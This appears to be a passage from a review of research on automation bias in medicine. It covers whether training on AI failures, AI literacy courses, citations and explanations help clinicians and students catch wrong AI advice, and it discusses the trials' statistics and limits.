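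The training therefore saved the students from having to learn from a serious mistake. In the simulation, a missed fault soon pushed the oxygen or pressure out of range, but a radiologist may not find out about a cancer that the AI missed until the patient returns a year later, if at all. Clinicians are less likely than the students to learn from their first miss, so practising beforehand could matter more for them.

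### Why practice may not carry over to other failures

Training on missed alarms had no visible effect on commission errors. With only 11 or 12 students in each group, the comparison has a margin of error of roughly 36 percentage points, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. But the team's earlier work also suggests that training on one kind of failure does not carry over to another. Bahner and colleagues report that students who had practised with false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not check the system more often when the aid gave no alarm.

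A likely reason is that the two errors require different habits. To catch a missed alarm, people have to look at the system when nothing seems wrong, whereas catching a false diagnosis requires comparing it with the evidence after an alarm has alerted them. On earlier diagnoses, students who went on to reject the false one had checked 89% of the relevant readings, while those who accepted it had checked 49%. The two groups did not differ in how much they checked when there was no alarm.

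Bahner and colleagues see this as partly good news, because people can distrust one function of a system without losing trust in the rest. But people may also keep trusting a function only because they have never seen it fail. The researchers recommend that training include failures of every function.

Training for software that marks mammograms needs to include both false marks and cancers the software left unmarked. A course built only on false marks could leave readers unprepared for the missed cancers, and Taib and colleagues found that readers did worse with AI on those cases.

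### A first failure and a second

The Berlin team then tested whether one false diagnosis protects people against the next. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first reported the experiment, which had 88 engineering students, in *Misuse of automation* (2010). All the students practised diagnosing faults by hand, passed a test and were warned to cross-check the aid. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. Everyone then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a false one.

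| Correct diagnoses before the final false one | Accepted it, with no earlier failure | Accepted it, after an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20% of the students accepted the false diagnosis when it was the first they had seen, and 5% accepted it when it was the second. The difference was statistically significant, but the numbers were small, with nine students accepting it in the first group and two in the second. This is the clearest evidence that encountering a failure reduces commission errors, although both failures in this study were of the same kind.

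The number of correct diagnoses between the earlier failure and the false diagnosis made no significant difference, but the figures are too small to show that the protection lasts. Among students who had seen an earlier failure, none accepted the false diagnosis after five correct ones and two did after 20. The protection may have begun to fade, or the difference may be due to chance.

Students' trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking stayed high throughout, and they looked at 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% among students who had not seen a failure. A hospital that measured only trust might therefore conclude that the training had worn off when staff were still checking the AI's diagnoses.

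Checking alone didn't always help. Of the 11 students who accepted the final false diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown, four of these five answered incorrectly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". A course that rewards people only for opening the right image or test result could miss the same problem.

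### Can training prevent automation bias?

A well-known review seems to contradict these results. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey also co-authored all the Berlin experiments.

In the review, "prevented" more plausibly means "eliminated" than "reduced at all". The experiments agree with the review on that reading, since 18% of the trained students still overlooked missed alarms and two of the 44 with an earlier failure still accepted a false diagnosis. The experiment with 88 students would be evidence against the review if it meant that training makes no difference. That reading is less plausible because in 2012 Manzey and colleagues wrote that their results supported the review's model, and in the same paper they suggested using experience of failures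 in training.

The Berlin results fit the review's claim about instructions better. Every student in the missed-alarm experiment had heard a warning, and eight in ten of those who received only the warning overlooked the first miss. The review also found that "simple practice" does not overcome people's tendency to stop monitoring automation. This need not count against training on failures, because someone can practise for a long time with a reliable system and never see it fail.

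Other kinds of teaching don't remove the problem either, since physicians who had taken an AI literacy course were still vulnerable to ChatGPT's mistakes. Failure-case training may make some errors less common, but hospitals should keep their other checks because trained staff may still miss the AI's mistakes.

### Choosing examples that teach when to defer

The Berlin students learned that the aid could fail, but not in which cases. Later researchers tried to teach people to recognise the types of case in which an AI is unreliable. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) describes a method for choosing examples for this kind of teaching.

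Their method assumes that people treat a new case as they learned to treat similar ones. For each past case, the lesson is to rely on the person or the AI, whichever is less likely to be wrong. An algorithm picks examples one at a time, choosing the one whose lesson would prevent the most errors across all similar cases. It can therefore choose cases where the AI does well and the person does badly, as well as the AI's failures.

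Learners first answer the example themselves, then see the correct answer and the AI's answer. Next they see two cases, one where the lesson still applies and one where it no longer does, along with words typical of the group. Finally, they write a rule for when to rely on the AI.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this on online workers who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty people learned from nine examples, then had to decide whether to use the AI's answer without seeing it. Another 50 had no teaching but could see the answer before deciding.

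The two groups scored about the same, 58.2 and 57.6 out of 100, on a measure of how closely their answers matched the correct ones. The taught group did better on questions they answered themselves (67.6 compared with 57.6) but worse on those they handed to the AI (50.7 compared with 57.8), because they deferred to it more often when it was wrong. The comparison may understate the value of teaching, because seeing the AI's answer gave the untaught group an advantage.

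Only 25 of the 50 people taught wrote accurate rules, such as that the AI was bad at a particular topic, even though its failures followed topics exactly. Clinicians are likely to meet failures with a much less regular pattern. The people who wrote accurate rules scored 62.8, while the others scored 53.5. The lessons may have helped them, or more careful people may have been better at both learning the rules and answering the questions.

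A third group learned from examples chosen by another method, without the contrasting cases. Only 14 of its 50 members wrote accurate rules, so the choice and presentation of examples seem to affect what people learn.

Training had a better result in the 2023 traffic-light experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, where it raised accuracy by about five percentage points. This training also took people back through any lesson they had got wrong. A simpler version, with practice and feedback but no written descriptions of the types of case, raised accuracy by about three points, which was not significant. The descriptions may explain the larger gain, but the two trained groups had similar accuracy and had also practised on different types of case.

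The same approach had no effect on multiple-choice questions, possibly because some participants learned inaccurate lessons. Stringham and colleagues tested whether the software that wrote the lessons could rediscover weaknesses they had already identified in several language models. On a five-point scale of how well its descriptions matched the known weaknesses, it never averaged more than 3.25. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually worked better.

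### Radiology residents and AI miscalls

There is little direct evidence from medicine. Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, studied eight radiology residents who scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia from 0 to 18 on 150 chest X-rays. They read 50 without AI, 50 with AI available on request and 50 with its score always on screen. Five experienced radiologists had agreed that an error of up to two points was acceptable.

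When the AI was wrong by between two and three points, the residents' errors grew at almost the same rate as the AI's. When it was wrong by more than three, their errors levelled off, and those of first-year residents tended to fall. The researchers call this resilience to AI errors, but the residents were still wrong by 2.75 to 2.88 points on average on these X-rays, which is outside the acceptable range.

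The study also can't show how much of this error the AI caused, because the residents did not read the same X-rays without it, and an X-ray that misleads the AI may be difficult for people too. All the residents saw examples of the AI's output beforehand, so the study doesn't test whether that preparation helped. It does suggest that training should include moderate errors, since people may notice the glaring ones anyway.

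Other ideas for teaching from AI errors remain untested. In an article for the American College of Radiology, Hodder, a medical student, proposes that hospitals build libraries of AI misinterpretations alongside their usual teaching files. In one suggested exercise, residents would review scans that the AI has flagged for bleeding around the brain, decide whether they agree and explain why.

Asking residents for reasons is sensible because it makes them look at the evidence instead of guessing whether the case is a trick. But a set of only flagged scans contains no bleeds that the AI missed. If the Berlin results carry over, this exercise would give residents practice against commission errors but little or none against omission errors. A hospital could fix this by adding unflagged scans, some with bleeds and some without.

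*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a way to collect such cases. Hospitals already hold morbidity and mortality meetings, where staff try to learn from cases that went badly. The paper would extend these meetings to AI failures and near misses, and have reviewers work out whether the cause was the model, how someone used it, the screen design or the workflow. The cause matters for teaching because clinicians learn little about the AI from a case where, for example, the software received the wrong patient data.

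Some training would change how clinicians question the AI. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that language models can anchor on a clinician's reasoning. For models that tend to agree with the user, it recommends training clinicians to ask for the model's list of possible diagnoses before entering their own. Clinicians can still reach their own diagnosis first, as long as they don't show it to the model. A course could show them a model agreeing with a wrong diagnosis they entered, then suggesting a better one when given the same case without it. Nobody has yet shown that such a demonstration improves clinicians' later decisions.

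### When early failures put people off a good system

Seeing an AI fail can also make people reject advice they should accept. Savardi and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them err, even when avoiding them is a mistake.

The Berlin experiments offer only limited reassurance. The early failure did not make students take significantly longer to verify diagnoses, so the extra checking seems to have added little time. But the main results concern trust, checking and the acceptance of one false diagnosis, so they show little about whether students became more likely to reject correct diagnoses. The readings in the simulation also gave a clear answer to anyone who understood them, which a scan often doesn't.

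In the traffic-light experiment, people trained on the AI's failures used its answers more often than untrained people. Their training also covered the AI's strengths, which may explain why they did not simply become more suspicious.

The right balance of AI failures and successes in training may depend on the clinician's experience. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) notes that novices tend to follow wrong advice because they are worse at detecting errors, while experts may reject good advice. A course that shows mostly failures could therefore suit a first-year resident but harm an experienced specialist. Nobody has tested this by giving both groups the same training, but a course designer can measure how each group responds to correct and wrong advice before teaching starts.

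### Designing a course

Someone choosing which failures to teach could start with two measures from Stringham and colleagues:

coverage = AI errors of this type ÷ all AI errors

error ratio = AI errors of this type ÷ correct outputs of this type

Suppose an AI made 100 errors on a hospital's past scans. Thirty were on scans with a looping blood vessel, and the AI was right on 60 other scans of this kind. This category has a coverage of 30% and an error ratio of 0.5, so the AI is wrong on one such scan in three. A broader category such as "difficult scans" might contain 80 of the errors but also 1,600 correct outputs. Its coverage would be 80%, but its error ratio would be only 0.05, so people taught about it would have little reason to doubt any particular output.

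Stringham and colleagues used 0.5 as the minimum error ratio worth teaching, but suggest that a lower minimum may be appropriate in medicine. Neither measure reflects how much harm an error does, so a rare failure that could kill a patient may deserve priority over a common but minor one. The Berlin results also support including at least one missed finding and one false alarm, even if the AI makes one of these errors much more often.

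Clinicians who use language models need a different set of training cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists ways these models fail that differ from typical human error. They invent content, change their answers when the same clinical information appears in a different order, go along with unsafe assumptions and answer the same question inconsistently. Learners could practise by entering a case twice with the facts in a different order and comparing the answers. This would show them that a fluent answer can be unstable, though matching answers could still be wrong.

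Training may need to show only a few failures. One or two changed the Berlin students' behaviour. In a computer simulation by Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, where learners applied every lesson perfectly, four well-chosen examples raised accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%, and 14 raised it only to 96.5%. Real people often miss the lesson, so it may be better to show several examples of a few important kinds of failure than one example each of many kinds.

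Training should mix these failures with correct outputs. If every practice case contains an error, a learner can get full marks by rejecting everything, and may carry that habit onto the ward. The Berlin team's training on missed alarms included two failures among ten faults. No experiment has compared different proportions of failures in training for clinicians.

A course can show AI errors more often than they occur in practice if it tells clinicians the real error rate and scores them separately on correct and wrong advice. Opening with several failures in a row may be unwise, although nobody has tested whether the order of cases affects how clinicians treat correct advice later.

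Feedback should come soon after each decision and cover the evidence as well as the answer. Some Berlin students looked at the right readings without taking them in, so learners should say what they see on the scan or in the test results before they learn whether the AI was right. The instructor can then show a similar case in which the AI gave the opposite result and was correct. The cases need outcomes confirmed by a biopsy or later scan, for example, or the course may teach people to reject correct advice.

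There is little evidence on when to repeat the training. The longest Berlin sessions lasted about two hours after the early failure, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects normally develop over months or years. A software update is one good reason for a refresher. Otherwise, a hospital could occasionally plant errors under safe conditions and repeat the training when staff begin to miss them.

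## Courses that teach clinicians about AI and its errors

Practice on an AI system's failures prepares clinicians for that system, whereas lessons from a general AI literacy course might carry over to a new tool. A hospital can also teach such a course without first collecting cases that its own AI got wrong. Few experiments have compared people who had this teaching with people who didn't, and the clearest ones tested school pupils and students flying a simulated aircraft. The best-known trial with physicians has no untrained group.

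### Trained physicians and planted errors

The trial that Qazi and colleagues report in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, using conventional reference sources and, if they wished, GPT-4o's recommendation for each case. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations available to a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

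*Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the trial's registration, describes a main score that rewarded reasoning as well as the final answer. For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. The graders did not know which advice a physician had received.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Advice with planted errors | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
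|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

Because participants were randomly assigned to receive the planted errors, those errors are by far the most likely cause of the gap. Reading the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

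The planted errors probably did more harm than the averages show, because the averages appear to cover all six vignettes and both groups had sound advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the raw gap in top-diagnosis accuracy on the other three was about 29 points, compared with 14 points in the table.

Some of that gap may come from missing the help of correct advice rather than from being misled by wrong advice, though, because Qazi and colleagues had no comparison without AI. Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment also lacked one.

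### Why the trial can't show whether the course worked

The trial's planted errors misled physicians who had been trained to use AI, but that doesn't show that better education wouldn't help. According to FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, participants needed at least ten hours of structured training with ChatGPT or a similar model, so the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, still concluded from the trial that AI literacy training doesn't prevent automation bias and that "The solution isn't better education."

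The trial cannot show whether the course protected physicians from the planted errors, because it did not test untrained physicians. The errors lowered trained physicians' scores by 14 points. If they would have lowered untrained physicians' scores by 25 points, the course prevented almost half of the harm. If the drop would have been 14 points, the course made no difference, and if it would have been eight, the course made matters worse.

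People can also wrongly credit the training in a trial of this kind. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial in Pakistan, in which 58 trained physicians worked through up to six vignettes with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%. The paper concludes that there is a critical need for AI education. But both groups had taken the training, so the difference shows the benefit of having the model and doesn't show how much, if at all, the course contributed to it.

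Comparison with an earlier trial that did not require training cannot establish whether training caused the much larger gain in Pakistan. In that earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians did not have to take a course first, and access to GPT-4 barely raised their scores. But the physicians in Pakistan who worked without a model scored about 30 points lower than those in the earlier trial, so physicians there had far more to gain from good advice. The trials also differed in their participants and cases, and any of these differences could explain the contrast.

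A later trial gives some support to the newsletter's preference for better design. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the vignettes. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark. For each recommendation, they saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light, which the researchers had derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

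So physicians still had room to improve after training, and information on the screen helped them make some of that improvement. The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the case-by-case signals. It also can't show that the signals could replace a course, because untrained physicians might have used them less well.

To find out whether a course reduces overreliance, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take it or not, then give half of each group flawed advice. They would then compare how much the flawed advice lowered scores in each group. If scores varied as much as they did in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, testing 44 trained and 44 untrained physicians would leave a margin of error of about eight points on the difference between the groups. If the course reduced the drop in scores by seven points, researchers would need about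 240 physicians in total to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Medical students

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, followed by a practice case. The students ranked their possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and then ranked them again. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate, 26 became less accurate and 94 did not change. The students who had done worst beforehand gained the most.

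The chatbot helped more students than it hurt. But every student heard the lecture, so there is no way to tell whether more than 26 would have been hurt without it.

Hayden and colleagues also asked students how much the AI had influenced them. Those who improved and those who got worse both gave higher ratings than those who stayed the same. The researchers take this as a sign that students could not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence. They may be right, but the ratings are weak evidence, because a student whose ranking changed after talking to a chatbot should report being influenced whichever way the change went. To test whether students could tell the difference, the researchers would have needed to ask them whether the change was for the better.

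*Effects of interacting with a large language model* (Kämmer, Hautz and colleagues, 2024) describes a planned experiment at the Charité medical school in Berlin that includes an untrained group. The plan was to randomly assign 158 fourth-year students to diagnose two difficult emergency cases with help from either ChatGPT or a human coach, with or without training first.

The training, however, covered clinical reasoning rather than AI literacy. Students read a short text on three common causes of diagnostic error (limited knowledge, settling on a diagnosis too early and overconfidence), with example questions to put to their assistant. All the students, trained or not, watched an introductory video about language models, and everyone who worked with ChatGPT learned that it can hallucinate (give confident but wrong answers). The experiment can therefore test whether a lesson on clinical reasoning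 helps students use an assistant, but not whether learning about AI's errors protects them.

The study also had no seeded errors. ChatGPT replied live, so students saw only the mistakes it happened to make. The plan was to classify those mistakes and the students' reactions, which could be informative if there were enough mistakes. *ChatGPT vs. Human?*, a poster of preliminary results, compares the two kinds of assistant but does not compare trained with untrained students. Students listed about five possible diagnoses per case with either kind of assistant.

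### Short lessons for school pupils

The randomised comparison closest to this question involved 36 final-year pupils at Estonian high schools. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), some pupils read a brief introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. The rest read the same introduction and then a lesson on how the model works, what it gets wrong and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of real mistakes. They spent an average of about four minutes on the whole text.

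All the pupils then did eight maths puzzles, each with a worked answer from ChatGPT. Four of the answers were wrong. The pupils decided whether to use each answer, and if they rejected it, they chose another from four options.

| ChatGPT's answer | Accepted after the introduction only | Accepted after the AI literacy lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Correct | 80.9% | 63.2% |

Underreliance rose by a statistically significant 18 points (p = 0.025), while the seven-point fall in overreliance was not significant. On these figures, the lesson would have done more harm than good even if the AI had been wrong half the time.

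The paper's title is more definite than its data justify. A rough 95% interval for the change in overreliance, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise, so a real benefit is quite possible. The data show no sign of better discrimination, however. The d′, calculated from the averages in the table, was about 0.73 without the lesson and 0.37 with it, though with so few pupils the difference could be due to chance. The researchers excluded five people who rushed through the lesson, which should, if anything, have made it look more effective.

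When pupils rejected a wrong answer from ChatGPT, they picked the correct option only 22 times out of 69 (32%). Guessing among four options would have given 25%.

Other short lessons have done better. Puppart and Aru cite two experiments in which a text reduced overreliance. One used a five-minute text, and the other used a short text warning people that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. They also cite a survey-based study in which clinicians chose antidepressants. Those who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who said they were extremely familiar with it. This fits the idea that knowledge protects people, but clinicians who know about machine learning may differ in other ways, and agreeing with an AI is not a mistake when the AI is right.

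A longer workshop in a French middle school had more encouraging results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) taught pupils aged about 13 to 15 for two hours. The pupils learned why language models produce wrong answers that sound fluent. They also practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, judging the answer and trying again when it fell short. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils who had not attended worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

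| Outcome | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used a poor suggested prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Used a good suggested prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The difference for good prompts was not significant, but the other differences were. Pupils who had attended the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. A course should aim for this kind of change, because pupils became more critical mainly where criticism was warranted. Their d′ for telling good prompts from poor ones was also higher (0.53 compared with 0.28), but this could be chance (p = 0.15). Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop helped pupils act on their doubts more than it helped them notice problems.

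The comparison is weaker than a randomised trial because the school timetable determined which classes attended, and those classes may already have been better at science. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The statistical tests also didn't account for pupils being assigned to the workshop by class, which can make an ordinary difference between classes look like an effect of teaching.

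Two hours of practice may teach more than four minutes of reading. The tasks also differed. The French pupils mostly had to recognise vague or incomplete answers, which they could improve by asking a better question. The Estonian pupils were given solutions that were complete and confidently worded but wrong, which is closer to the errors Qazi and colleagues put in their vignettes. A clinician who learns to ask a chatbot for missing details may still accept a wrong diagnosis when no details are missing.

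Both experiments are a reason not to judge a course by what people say about it. The Estonian pupils who read the lesson felt significantly better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they handled its advice no better. In the French school, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about their views of AI barely correlated with their science scores (0.01).

### Teaching people about automation bias itself

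Older aviation research tested a narrower lesson, on people's tendency to rely too much on automation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier and others, describes an experiment with 144 students. They kept a symbol on a moving target while watching several gauges and a map, and an automated aid announced when they needed to press a button. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six false instructions.

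The students knew that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and map were always right. They worked alone or in pairs, as 96 crews in total. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second group that they must. They also told a third group that they must check, but first taught them that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, and explained what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them.

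| What the students learned | Average commission errors, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid | 3.31 |
| They must check the aid, and why people fail to | 2.59 |

Teaching students about automation bias reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instructions. Ordering them to check had no significant effect. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" added to every instruction from the aid, but neither this nor having a second person in the crew had a significant effect.

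Skitka reports that the third group also did significantly better than the second, but the published averages and standard deviations make that difference look less certain. Assuming 32 crews in each group, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.7 fewer errors to 0.2 more. The gain over the usual instructions is more certain, with an interval of 0.4 to 2.1 fewer errors.

Explaining the problem may work better than giving an order because people then know what the mistake looks like while they are making it. That is only a guess, since the experimenters did not test why the lesson worked. They also reported only the two kinds of error, so it isn't clear whether the third group ignored more of the aid's correct instructions. Students had little reason to do so in this task, because a glance at a gauge showed whether the aid was right.

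The lesson had no significant effect on omission errors, although it covered them explicitly. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. With 32 crews in each group, the margin of error on a comparison is about 0.9 events, so the experiment could have failed to detect a halving of these errors. A weaker effect on omission errors would be plausible, though, because people have no cue to check when the aid misses an event.

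Practice with missed alarms reduced omission errors in the Berlin experiments. The tasks differed from those in the teaching studies, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a hospital worried about omission errors has better reason to add practice cases than more teaching.

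## Why knowing that AI errs does not reveal which output is wrong

An AI's error rate is an average over many cases, so it doesn't show a clinician whether the output for one patient is wrong. If an AI is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases, a clinician who knows this and rejects ten outputs at random will, on average, catch one error and discard nine correct answers. To do better, the clinician needs a reason to doubt some outputs more than others.

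### What it takes to doubt one output

That reason has to come from evidence about the case. The doctor may find it in the image, the patient's history, their own medical knowledge or an outside source, such as a guideline or a colleague. Bayes' rule separates this evidence from the error rate:

odds that this output is wrong = odds that any output is wrong × strength of the evidence

The strength of a piece of evidence is how often it appears when the AI is wrong, divided by how often it appears when the AI is right. Evidence that is equally common in both cases has a strength of 1 and should not change a clinician's estimate of whether the AI is wrong.

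Suppose software marks aneurysms and 90% of its marks are right, so any given mark has a 10% chance of being wrong. Suppose also that 60% of the wrong marks sit on an ordinary loop in a blood vessel, but only 5% of the right ones do. Because a loop is 12 times as common under wrong marks, a radiologist who sees one should put the chance that the mark is wrong at 57%. If there is no loop, the chance is about 4%.

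If the hospital now announces that the software is wrong 20% of the time, not 10%, the two chances rise to 75% and about 10%. Every mark is more doubtful than before, but the marks on loops are still the most doubtful, and a radiologist who can't recognise a loop is no better at picking out the errors. The new figure gives them no evidence about which marks are wrong, although it changes how much evidence they need before overruling the AI.

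Failure-case training can go further, because it can teach a radiologist what a loop under a mark means.

### Good estimates and poor decisions

The clearest demonstration is Experiment 1 by Vicente and Matute, in which students classified pictures of tissue with help from an AI that was wrong on 16.7% of them. At the end, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. Those who had read nothing about its accuracy came closest, at 22.3% on average. Those who had read "20% wrong" estimated 27.3%, and those who had read "80% correct" estimated 35%. Yet the students who came closest had the highest error rate (29%) on the pictures that the AI got wrong.

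These results do not show that an accurate estimate does harm. All three groups overestimated how often the AI erred, so the most accurate group was the one with the lowest estimate. Students who follow an AI's wrong advice presumably notice fewer of its errors, which would lower their estimate. The students also gave their estimates after the task, and some may have realised only towards the end how often the AI had failed.

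Still, knowing the error rate did not help these students recognize when to check the AI's advice. They came away believing that more than one in five recommendations was wrong, but they had often followed the wrong ones, even though the right answer was visible each time.

*Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* tested whether asking physicians to judge every AI output makes their own diagnoses more accurate. Twenty physicians read 20 medical histories, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and half also had to say whether the correct diagnosis was on the list. That half diagnosed no more accurately than the others, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%. With only ten physicians in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. But we would expect this result if the question made physicians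 think about the AI without telling them anything new about the patient.

Medical students also seem to find it hard to spot AI errors. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites a study by Waldock and colleagues in which students identified a language model's errors with only 56% accuracy, even after training in how to evaluate its output.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

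Some newer systems try to provide the missing evidence by citing their sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, CORA, a language model that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook before it answers. They recruited 46 physicians from 21 countries, nearly half with at least ten years' experience after residency.

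Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After choosing an answer, they saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, and rated whether each passage supported that answer. They could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across the 736 decisions, and only one physician did worse with CORA than without it.

The published counts also make it possible to work out how the physicians did when CORA was right and when it was wrong.

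| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physicians correct before seeing it | Physicians correct after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| Wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |
| All | 736 | 70.8% | 82.6% |

The first row shows a large gain, but the second shows a loss. Physicians started with the right answer in 48 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, and they kept it in 31 of those 48 (64.6%). In the other 44, physician and AI were both wrong at the start, and no physician ended up with the right answer.

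How well the physicians resisted wrong advice depended heavily on whether they thought the citations supported it. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they judged that none of the passages supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they judged that at least one did. The same judgment helped them when CORA was right, as they corrected 77% of their wrong first answers when they saw support for CORA's answer and 34% when they didn't.

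The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations, which help indicate whether an individual answer is right. Three physicians rated the cited passages for each of 192 questions. When most of them saw support for CORA's answer, it was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not. A lack of support was about 3.6 times as likely when CORA was wrong as when it was right, and it raised the chance of an error from 12.5% to 34%.

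CORA was wrong on about 24 of these questions, and its citations appeared to support about 11 of the wrong answers. A doctor who accepted every answer with apparent support would miss nearly half of the errors. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can concern the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question, and the physicians did not reliably notice when that fact was missing.

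These results don't prove that citations made the physicians give up right answers. The researchers did not vary the citations at random, and every physician saw some. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who found the answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously. The contrast between 92% and 35% is based on only 48 decisions. The researchers say that settling the question would require an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with good citations, merely relevant ones and none at all.

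### When doctor and AI make the same mistake

A doctor may give the same wrong answer as an AI without having copied it. Some patients have symptoms that point to the wrong disease, which can mislead both the doctor and the language model. To find out how much of the agreement comes from the advice, researchers need to know how often doctors make the same mistake without the advice.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a trial that included this comparison. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using cases the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. In 140 randomly selected consultations, an AI assistant listened and showed the doctor possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, the assistant also listened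 and generated diagnoses, but the doctor could not see them.

The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it. In 29 of these (57%), the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion. When the wrong suggestion was hidden, the doctor's first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 consultations (40%), so the 57% figure alone would overstate how much doctors over-relied on the assistant.

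The display may have caused only about 17 percentage points of the agreement, and roughly 70% of the matches might have happened anyway. The 95% interval for the display's effect runs from 3 points fewer matches to 37 points more (p = 0.09), so the trial is compatible with either no overreliance or a great deal of it.

Shared mistakes may also have come from the trial's design, which gave the assistant only the information in the conversation. If a doctor suspected a stomach problem and asked only about the stomach, the assistant would have had little basis for suggesting anything else. A wrong suggestion could then stem from the doctor's own hunch but look like independent support for it. When a doctor and an AI rely on the same incomplete history, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two people who examined the patient separately.

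If a study counts only how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice, its count includes mistakes they would have made without the advice. A safeguard that makes clinicians doubt the AI can't prevent those mistakes.

The assistant helped overall. One of the doctor's three diagnoses was correct in 62.3% of consultations without it and 74.6% with it, after statistical adjustment. The gain came mostly from the hardest ones, and doctors did slightly worse with the assistant in the easiest quarter of cases. The trial was small, and one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

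### Explanations that don't expose the error

Explanations are a more common way of trying to give clinicians evidence about each output. In principle, a doctor who can see why the AI reached its answer can reject it if the reason is bad.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea in 2022 and early 2023 with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden inability to get enough oxygen, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. An AI gave its own estimates, and half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced its estimates.

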